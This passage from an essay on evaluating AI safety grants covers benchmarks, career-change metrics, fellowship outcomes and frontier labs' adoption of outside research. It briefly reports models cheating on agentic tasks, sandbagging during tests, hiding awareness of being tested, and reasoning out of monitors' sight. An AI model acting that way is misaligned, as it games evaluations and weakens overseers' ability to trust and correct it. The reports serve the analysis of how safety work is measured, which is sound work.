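A safety property can be important even if scores on its benchmark correlate highly with capability. Truthful AI may well be safer, but if ordinary progress will improve truthfulness anyway, a grant adds less. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useful, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. The correlations also can't prove that capability raised the safety scores, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. This objection is weaker for TruthfulQA, where the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chatbots.

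Later studies suggest that the link depends heavily on the benchmark and how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was only 0.16 when the researchers counted just how often a model recognised safe behaviour. The main score was also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

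They also found that small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better at recognising safe behaviour tended to do worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In the earlier results, with 26 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval could easily be chance, but the 0.81 for TruthfulQA could not.

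*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality, but it measured quality by users' votes, an imperfect measure of capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that about 68% relied on single, isolated exchanges with a model, unlike many real uses of AI. A benchmark can therefore be independent of capability and still be a poor sign of safety. A funder that counts benchmark gains should at least ask for the benchmark's correlation with capability among current models, and for results with the model held fixed.

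### Paper counts when AI systems write papers

The Italian and NIH records come from a time when a paper usually took months of human work, so finishing one was some evidence of effort and skill. AI systems can now run many of the experiments and write much of the text. Suppose a strong research group produces four good papers a year and a weak group produces one. If each group uses AI to add 20 minor papers, the totals become 24 and 21. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1, even though the strong group still does four times as much good work.

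More papers also mean more reference lists, which could raise everyone's citation counts. Comparing papers with others from the same year and field, as Abramo and D'Angelo did, would correct for a general rise. It wouldn't help if some groups gained far more citations than others by writing many papers that cite their own earlier ones.

Paper and citation counts miss some useful work, because AI safety researchers often publish preprints, blog posts and technical reports, and databases of journal articles leave out many of these. Open Philanthropy's account of its AI governance grants, for example, is a blog post. A published paper may also already be out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines whether published results for an old model such as GPT-3.5 are any evidence of what AI can do now. For a group that tests models, the number of evaluations may matter less than whether the results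 appear while companies still use those models.

A funder could remove the reward for volume by asking each group for its two best papers, as the Italian assessment did for each professor. Abramo and D'Angelo criticise that rule for ignoring the rest of a professor's work. But when papers take little effort to produce, ignoring most of them may be an advantage, because the funder has time to read the two that remain.

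## Hires and career changes as signs of success

Funders pay for courses, fellowships and career advice largely to increase the number of people who enter AI safety. People change careers for many reasons, so this number doesn't by itself show how much a programme contributed, though it may seem a more solid sign of success than the number of papers because training a researcher takes much longer than producing a paper. To find out how much it contributed, a programme usually has to ask the people who changed careers, so the evidence comes mostly from surveys and follow-up interviews.

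### How 80,000 Hours scored career changes

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to measure its impact in "plan changes", or moves into higher-impact careers made at least partly because of its advice. It rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how much good it expected its own contribution to do. A successful move into one of its priority careers, such as AI safety research, usually got at least a 10, and bigger moves into more senior posts got 100. It called the sum of these ratings "impact-adjusted significant plan changes".

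The ratings were supposed to reflect counterfactual effects, so staff reduced a rating if the person might have made the change anyway, or would probably have made it a few years later. These reductions ranged from 20% or less to 80% or more. For example, Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to advise OpenAI on policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move into this kind of work forward by two years, so the organisation could take credit for only those two years of his career.

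The scale originally stopped at 10. The organisation aimed to triple its annual total in 2017 but dropped the target halfway through the year. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* explains that the metric didn't properly capture the value of the changes the organisation most wanted, and that those changes took one to three years to bring about. The organisation then added the two higher ratings. On the new scale, its annual total doubled from roughly 1,200 points in 2016 to 2,400 in 2017. Without the higher ratings, the total grew by 31%.

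The new scale was probably more accurate, because a few career changes may well matter far more than the rest. But it also made the total depend on very few judgements, as the record up to the end of 2018 shows.

| Rating | Number of changes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The top 21 changes made up 1% of the list but nearly half of the points. The one person rated 1,000 accounted for around two-fifths of the 2017 total. Nobody else earned that rating in 2018, and the total fell to about 1,700, well short of the target of 2,200. If that person is left out of the 2017 figure, the total grew by 31% in 2018, coincidentally the same percentage as the year before.

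Rating standards also changed. 80,000 Hours recorded 50 new rated-10 career changes in 2017 and 38 in 2018, but later realised that its staff had become stricter about what earned a 10, which made the 2018 figure about 20% too low. The corrected figure would be about 48, so the stricter standard explains most of the fall.

### What the follow-up interviews found

Ajeya Cotra, the grantmaker mentioned earlier, contacted some of the people behind the top career changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours then re-examined its records under a stricter standard, and five of the 21 changes rated 100 or more at the end of 2018 failed to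 meet it.

How much a factor of two matters depends on what each change was worth. 80,000 Hours calculated that it had spent $45,000 and 0.45 years of staff time per 100 points. It thought a typical rated-100 change was worth at least a year of its own staff's work, or 2.2 times the staff time spent. Halving the impact lowers that ratio to 1.1, so the programme would barely break even on this measure. But the donors and researchers it consulted typically valued a rated-100 change at $1 million to $3 million in donations. Even at half the impact, those figures would make the advice an excellent use of money, though 80,000 Hours warned of significant reasons to think them too high.

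The main error was to take people at their word when they said 80,000 Hours had changed their careers. Many already had ties to the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has other ways of helping people change careers. Someone who credits a conversation with an adviser may not think to mention friends who would have suggested the same job six months later. People may also want to be kind to an organisation that helped them, especially when its staff are asking the questions.

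The metric had other faults. When 80,000 Hours took credit for speeding up a career change, it didn't properly subtract the skills and contacts the person would have gained by staying on their previous path. It also spent a lot of effort on the metric, which many donors didn't find useful and which often didn't help it set its own priorities.

Even with better interviews, it is hard to divide credit between programmes. Suppose a student takes an introductory course, then gets career advice, then wins a fellowship, and would have given up if any one of the three had been missing. Each programme has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, so a funder that supports all three will count three researchers instead of one. If any one of the three would have been enough, each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although together they produced a researcher. A funder can avoid the overcounting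 in the first case by asking each person about all the programmes it supports at once.

In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one staff-year building two new ways to assess career changes, replacing its earlier approach. One used fixed criteria so that staff could rate many changes quickly and consistently. With the other, staff examined in depth the few changes that accounted for most of the expected value, including what else had influenced them and what would have happened otherwise.

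The in-depth measure was the better of the two, but the staff member who used to run the evaluation later wrote that it lagged by years and took hundreds of hours to put together. Part of the delay is unavoidable, since it takes a few years to see whether a move into AI policy lasts. The measure also depended on judgement calls, and the same person could rate the same case differently on different occasions. It captured only a small fraction of 80,000 Hours' impact, and outsiders couldn't check the case studies because they were confidential. The quicker measure lagged too, and the organisation wasn't sure how well it tracked the in-depth one. It ended up weighing several sources of evidence, including surveys by other groups, instead of relying on a single number.

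A measure that takes years to produce arrives too late for most grant renewals, but it could still show funders how far to trust the quicker measures. For example, if in-depth interviews with 20 people support only half of what a grantee claimed about them, the funder can halve the claims about similar people who weren't interviewed.

### MATS and its alumni

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley or London that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors. It reports its results mainly as counts. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, had slightly different numbers by September 2026, and the numbers in an earlier call differed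 from both.

| Where MATS gives the figures | Participants | Papers | Citations | Share working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for summer 2026 | 446 | Over 150 | Over 7,400 | About 80% of alumni |
| Call for autumn 2026 | Over 500 | Over 200 | Over 12,300 | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 |
| Home page, September 2026 | 631 | Over 220 | Over 19,000 | 75% of alumni |

The fall from 80% to 75% may come from including recent fellows, who may still be studying or looking for work, rather than from alumni doing worse. A funder who saw only one of these figures wouldn't know how much it depended on the cut-off date. Citations grew more than two and a half times while the number of papers grew by about half. Most of the new citations were probably to older papers, so they are weak evidence of how the latest fellows are doing.

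In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ended between early 2022 and summer 2023, about their careers since. MATS reports that 72 people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on making AI systems safe and controllable, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% through independent research. Since starting the fellowship, 68% had published safety research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

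### What the alumni figures leave out

A response rate of 46% means that about 85 of roughly 157 alumni didn't reply. The true share working in the field would be 36% if none of them did and 90% if all of them did, compared with 78% among those who replied. It is likely to be nearer the middle of that range and probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS treats the results of a later survey, which 123 alumni answered in 2025, as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

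Even a complete survey wouldn't show what the fellowship added. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, and people who get through a selection like that might have found their way into AI safety without help. Many were keen, since 30% of those who answered the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. If 60% of fellows would have entered the field anyway, a programme with 80% of its alumni in the field has added only 20 researchers per 100 fellows.

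MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the fellowship. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, the share of respondents whose publication depended on MATS could be from about 16% to 55%.

The founders gave more specific answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says on the MATS home page that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the fellowship, because the founders got to know and trust each other there. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, said in the survey that something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that the fellowship had brought it forward by more than a year. Both count equally towards the 10%, although only Hobbhahn credits the fellowship with his organisation's existence.

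Comparing the last people admitted to MATS with those on its waiting list, as suggested earlier for grant applicants, would be a better guide than alumni's guesses. Suppose MATS traced 60 people from each group and found 80% of the fellows and 60% of the others in the field. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 36. One cohort would be enough to detect a large effect, and several would give a more precise estimate. Some people on the waiting list would join other programmes, but they belong in the comparison because some fellows would have done the same without MATS.

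Neither comparison accounts for displacement. If an employer will fill five posts either way, an alumnus who takes one displaces another candidate, and the gain is only the difference between the two. How much this matters depends on what limits hiring. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that many organisations lack senior people who can supervise new staff. If so, training more junior researchers adds few people to the field, while training a future supervisor or founder creates posts for others. The 10% who started organisations may therefore matter more than the 80% who work in the field.

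The same interviews suggest that some of the benefit comes from better matching between candidates and jobs. Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust who have worked with the candidate, and a fellowship provides those. An employer who hires a better researcher as a result benefits, even if the number of researchers stays the same. But some interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. They also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take it over. If they are right, a first job in AI safety will become a weaker sign of a lasting career.

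A new hire also takes up senior colleagues' time. 80,000 Hours admitted that it had given this too little thought when it surveyed employers about the value of recent recruits, and said that readers should rely less on the dollar values employers gave. An employer who says it would take a large donation to make up for losing a recent recruit may be thinking of the recruit's work and forgetting the months of management it required.

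MATS accepts much of this criticism. Its *Impact Analyst*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes the organisation's view of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would collect data on fellows' careers, have a random sample of informed evaluators review it, and estimate the value of one extra fellow or mentor, measuring counterfactual impact, "not raw outcome counts". The salary is at most $185,000, which is less than 1% of what MATS directs towards research each year if that comes to at least $20 million (MATS puts it at "tens of millions"). That seems cheap for an organisation deciding how fast to grow, although the analyst may need several years to answer the hardest questions.

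### Whether a job at a frontier lab counts for or against

Everything so far assumes that a career in AI safety is good for safety. Some funders would doubt that when the employer is a frontier lab. This is sign uncertainty again, and even people who agree about the risks of AI disagree about whether these jobs help or harm safety.

Some MATS alumni are among the hardest cases to judge. MATS's report on the 2024 survey lists three people who described their work as AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another combined pretraining with alignment at the same company, and the third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Two of the three replied too late to be included in the published statistics, which put the share in capabilities work at 1.4%. Including them would raise it to about 4%. MATS deserves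 credit for listing them, because a table of alumni hired by leading labs would have made all three look like successes.

Anyone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous should probably count the first of these as harm. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives "it's complicated" as its overall recommendation, but argues that most jobs at these companies speed up progress towards systems that could cause a catastrophe, and that training larger models on more data probably does so most. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing the risk, and considers some of them among the most valuable anywhere.

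A lab would often have filled a harmful job anyway, but 80,000 Hours thinks this is a weak reason to conclude that taking the job does little harm. The person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that labs are short of talent. In any case, the same reasoning should apply to safety jobs. A training programme can't claim full credit for the safety researchers it sends to a lab and then excuse the participants who join pretraining teams on the grounds that somebody else would have done the work.

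Others object even to safety researchers working at the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In at least one case, safety work has arguably sped up the whole field. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a way to make them do what people want, but it also made them much more useful. Bengio accepts that safety researchers have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and says it needs people like those he is urging to leave.

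Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made the strongest case for working inside frontier AI companies in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away, because the remaining developers don't want to slow down and would take most of the talent and investment. The world would gain a little time but lose work that only a frontier company can do, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering evidence about what the newest models can do. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

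Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, argues more narrowly that a particular job there can be worth doing even if the company as a whole does harm. He thinks the company is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His own job is to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. He concedes that too much of the field's talent may be gathering at one company, and that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues could all distort a person's judgement. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic could play an important part in that.

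Karnofsky's argument is about everyone leaving at once, while a funder of a fellowship has to estimate the value of a few more people joining. An extra safety researcher could matter a great deal on a small team, or very little on a large one that the company's leaders ignore. Bengio's argument has a similar gap, because safety work could fail to slow the race and still make the resulting models less dangerous. Resolving the disagreement therefore requires knowing what particular teams achieve, which a count of hires doesn't measure.

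Suppose a fellowship places ten alumni at frontier labs, eight in safety research and two in pretraining. One funder values each safety researcher at 1 and each pretraining researcher at −3, for a total of 8 − 6 = 2. Another thinks safety researchers mostly help the labs ship models sooner and values them at −0.5 instead, for a total of −4 − 6 = −10. A grantee that reports which team each person joined lets each funder calculate its own total. Reporting only the number of hires in effect gives every hire a weight of 1.

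Harmful outcomes are also less likely to appear in the records. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had rated only five of more than 2,000 plan changes as negative, and it thought it had probably missed many others. It later learned of one person who had published biology research after a reassuring advice call and came to regret it, because the work might help others develop dangerous technologies. In the MATS survey, one respondent thought the fellowship had led them into technical research but was less than 70% sure that this was good.

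Alumni also change jobs, sometimes soon after a survey. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the risks AI companies were taking. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the warning, which suggests that people can stay at a lab and still speak out. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes Benton's move two weeks earlier to METR, the independent evaluator. Benton hopes to make the frontier more visible to people outside the companies, and experience inside one presumably helps. A funder who shares Bengio's view would have counted Benton's job as a failure in August and a success in October, and would therefore need to survey alumni more than once and ask what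 they learned in the jobs they left.

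## Adoption of research by frontier AI companies

A frontier lab's use of a grantee's work is a sign of success that doesn't depend on the grantee's own account. In the hypothetical grant, one lab's adoption of the testing tool raised the estimated chance of preventing a catastrophe tenfold. But that calculation treated adoption as a single event, and labs use outside research in many ways, from citing it in a footnote to cancelling a release because of it.

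### Forms of adoption and the records they leave

Labs describe some of this use in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The table lists four forms of adoption, from weakest to strongest.

| Form of adoption | Usual public record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's paper cites the work | The reference list | Whether anyone at the lab used it |
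| An outsider tests a model before release | A passage in the system card, sometimes a report by the evaluator | What the lab did about the result |
| The lab uses a tool in production | A paper or blog post, if the lab chooses to write one | How much staff rely on it |
| A result changes a release decision | Often nothing | What the lab would have done otherwise |

Citations are easy to count, but the strongest forms of adoption are the hardest to document. A lab that delays a model because of a test, for example, has little reason to say so. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of which outside safety research the labs use, so a funder has to trace individual cases.

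### METR's evaluations

The evaluator METR is one of the easier cases to trace because it publishes so much about its work. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for testing whether frontier systems can act as autonomous agents and helping companies and governments run such tests. The donors were therefore paying partly for labs to use the work. METR also lists Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

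METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees, but the companies let it use their models for free. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, named both employee donations and free model access as sources of conflicting incentives.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement.

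A partnership can mean quite limited access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it let METR (2026) test the model, read its unedited reasoning and see information about internal incidents. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It also warned against treating the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

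A funder who counted adoptions would count this evaluation as one adoption. Its most useful finding may have been that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

### Whether METR changed what Anthropic did

Anthropic has given METR more to review, including one report with a recorded revision. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR (2026) expected the public text to resemble. A funder could compare the two versions with METR's comments. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

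The most important possible effect came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

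The evidence for crediting METR with both decisions is weak. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already warned in the previous version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also based its decision on the models it expected to build, while METR's comment was about models that existed in July. If a funder thinks there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would have made the same announcement without METR, METR gets a fifth of the credit, which its many donors then share.

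METR's earlier work may have mattered more. METR developed a prototype of the approach in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models reach set levels of capability, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on this approach. Without that work, Anthropic might have had no threshold to cross, or a different one. This kind of influence is hard to count because companies can adopt a policy without mentioning where the idea came from.

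### Apollo Research and Epoch AI in OpenAI's system cards

Apollo Research, whose founders met through the MATS fellowship, tests models for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section of less than a page on Apollo's evaluation and two sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute. A funder of MATS could reasonably count the Apollo section as a distant result of its grants.

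Apollo had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model tried to guess what the test was measuring and adjust its behaviour. Forkast reports that it guessed completely wrong in about 70% of these cases. A result like that might lead a lab to change how it trains its next model, or only to add a paragraph to a system card. A count of outside evaluations would rise by one in either case.

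Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. A month later, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for OpenAI's newest models and discussed an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" right after the tests for AI self-improvement. The name suggests that OpenAI calculates its own version of the index.

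OpenAI's adaptation of the index is fairly good evidence that it finds the work useful, because adapting an index takes more effort than citing it. But the index measures capability, which labs also want to know for commercial reasons. A lab that calculates the index from its own benchmarks could also train its models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Tools that labs build themselves

The clearest recent example of a lab adopting an interpretability tool in its safety work involved no outside grantee. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic. One copy of a model turns an internal state into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description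 has to carry information about the state.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now also runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text.

A funder considering a grant for a similar tool should ask what an outside group would add. If the lab's own team would have built the tool six months later, the grant makes it available six months sooner. Outside research may still have helped the team get started, but the only public trace of that help would be a citation, which is the weakest form of adoption in the table.

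### What a lab's choice reveals

Adoption is attractive as an indicator partly because it requires a lab to commit resources and is therefore hard to fake. Frontier labs also control the systems that matter most, so a method that one lab applies to every model it trains can affect outcomes more than many papers that only academics read.

However, the work that labs find most useful is also the work they are most likely to do anyway. Suppose a funder can support either a tool that makes AI agents more reliable or one that detects a rare kind of deception. There is a 60% chance that labs would adopt the first, but a 90% chance that they would soon have built it anyway. For the second, both chances are 10%. The first grant therefore has a 6% chance of causing an adoption that wouldn't otherwise have happened (0.6 × 0.1), and the second a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9). If both tools reduce risk equally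 when used, the funder should prefer the second, even though it would expect six times as many adoptions from the first.

Public records also miss much of labs' use of outside research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Labs presumably have the same reason to keep quiet about some of the outside methods they use. Asking grantees would favour the well connected, because those with friends at a lab may hear that their work is in use while others never find out.

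The most serious omission from measures of adoption is work meant to constrain labs. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to work with METR and give it access among the factors that determine how much auditing it can do. A lab can decline to cooperate with an evaluator it expects to be harsh. No lab will volunteer for a study of how to enforce penalties against it, and system cards will not mention the work of a journalist who exposes a broken safety promise. A count of partnerships would also leave out METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, though they gave the public information produced without the developers' involvement.

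Before each grant, a funder could decide whether adoption by AI companies is a reasonable goal. For a testing tool, it usually is. For research on liability law, the funder should look at adoption by courts and legislatures instead, and treat enthusiasm from the companies as a reason to check whether the proposal would constrain them at all.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of labs adopting safety research. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training rewards the first model for outputs that the second scores highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version that used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. By early 2022, OpenAI had applied the method to language models,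 and its testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, released later that year, and the other leading labs used it as well.

This was an enormous success by any measure of adoption, but whether it reduced risk is still disputed. As the previous section mentioned, critics argue that it made models more useful, which attracted investment and intensified the race between labs. It may also hide problems, since a model trained to win approval can learn to sound right when it is wrong.

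Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, argued in 2023 that the work had done little to speed up AI. Training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he said, and companies would have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding the method back might have left people underestimating what models could do until a more sudden jump later, and that researchers needed a simple, working method before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising a model on tasks that people can't judge.

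Christiano's reply is persuasive about the size of the harm, but the same reasoning reduces the credit a funder could claim. If companies would have adopted the method a year later anyway, a funder who had paid for it would be responsible for one year of extra commercial pressure and one year of better-behaved models. The argument about harder problems is the stronger defence, because companies might not have done that research on their own. Its strength depends on what the later research achieved, which the number of labs using the original method doesn't measure.

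### When the meaning of adoption changes

Until late 2026, labs that invited outside evaluators usually did so by choice. On 3 December, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement is voluntary, but a company that breaks it will have to explain why to the government.

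Being hired is therefore weaker evidence of an evaluator's quality than it was. Suppose half of all evaluators are good, and labs with a free choice would hire 60% of the good ones and 10% of the others. A hired evaluator then has an 86% chance of being good. If the deadline leads labs to hire 90% of the good ones and 60% of the others, that chance falls to 60%. Not being hired becomes stronger evidence of low quality, because the chance that an evaluator without a contract is good falls from 31% to 20%.

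The labs' motives may change too. A lab that volunteers for scrutiny probably wants to learn something, while a lab with four weeks to find an auditor may prefer one that won't cause trouble. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A count of paid contracts would also leave out METR, which accepts no compensation for its assessments.

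A funder can learn more from an audit by asking whether the auditor saw internal systems, whether the lab could block the auditor's conclusions, and whether the lab changed anything afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If other labs do the same, access will be a weaker sign of an evaluator's quality, even as it makes the audits more useful.

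A lab's research priorities can also change. On the same day as the White House announcement, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only a model's written reasoning may miss more, and tools that read its internal states become more valuable.

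Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve more directly. Both labs may now be less likely to adopt work from an outside group with a five-year plan to explain networks completely, even if its research is as good as before. Anthropic shifted partly because a full explanation has proved difficult, which should lower a funder's estimate of the group's chance of success. But the labs are also putting less of their own effort into the problem, so any progress an outside group makes is less likely to duplicate theirs. For a hits-based funder, the second effect could outweigh the first, making the grant more valuable even though adoption is less likely.

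## Citations and other traces in policy documents

Funders have to look for the effects of research meant to constrain AI companies outside those companies, usually in what governments write and do. The invented grant promised one citation in a policy document, and such citations are now easy to count. The University of Hull's *Overton Index*, a library guide, describes a database of more than 21 million policy documents and suggests using it to support applications for grants and tenure. The grant database that Wang and colleagues use covers 10.9 million policy documents, so a funder can also look up citations grant by grant.

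### How databases find policy citations

Overton, launched in 2019, collects documents from the public websites of governments, parliaments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. Its software looks for text that resembles a reference and compares the title, source and year with records in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. Overton checks references to other policy documents against its own collection, so it counts a citation of a think tank's report only if it has already indexed the report.

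*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million of these documents and found research citations in only 7.7%. The first two columns of the table come from that paper, and the third follows from them.

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all research-citing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
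| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | 52% |
| International bodies | 8.0% | 20.9% | 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | 24% |
| Other | 0.3% | 68.3% | 3% |

Think tanks publish only 6% of policy documents but about a quarter of those that cite research. 38.0% of think tank documents cite other policy documents, compared with 7.4% of government documents. Many AI governance groups are think tanks, so grantees of the same funder could raise one another's citation counts without any official reading their work. A funder who uses these counts should at least separate government citations from the rest.

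### What the counts miss and what they inflate

Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, tried to collect every policy document on childhood obesity that the government of New South Wales produced between 2000 and 2015. They found 86. Of these, 28% were not public and came from the health ministry on request. Just 24% were public and cited peer-reviewed research on obesity, so an automatic search would have found no such citations in the other three-quarters.

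Many of those documents still used research. Some quoted findings without a source, and others cited a commissioned review but not the studies in it. Newson and colleagues did not look for cabinet briefings or internal minutes, which were likely to be confidential.

Secrecy is probably a bigger problem in AI policy. A June 2026 executive order directs US agencies to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which AI models need special attention, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A group whose research shaped those benchmarks might never get a public citation.

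English documents make up 67.1% of Overton's collection but contain 83.3% of the research citations it finds. Murat and colleagues explain that the software works best on Western reference styles and often misses Chinese and Japanese ones. Documents about law also cite research less than those about health or the economy, so citation counts put groups that work on AI legislation at a disadvantage.

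Other citations overstate a paper's influence. Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, searched for documents citing 110 papers from a British research unit on maternal and newborn health, and one of them read every document found. Overton returned 188 documents, but only 115 remained after they removed duplicates, errors and irrelevant citations. In 14 cases, the document cited the paper in a list of excluded evidence.

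Even a genuine citation may be weak evidence that research influenced policy. Szomszor and Adie (2022) found that about a third of all research citations in *Overton* come from documents that contain at least 100 of them. Newson and colleagues found that some research was cited to support side remarks, and that officials may have added some to justify a decision they had already made. They conclude that a citation shows the work was accessible and relevant to the topic, but not that it influenced the policy.

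Citations also arrive late. The median delay in Tunn and colleagues' study was 183 weeks, or about three and a half years, and a two-year grant would be over by then.

### Comparing citations with other evidence of influence

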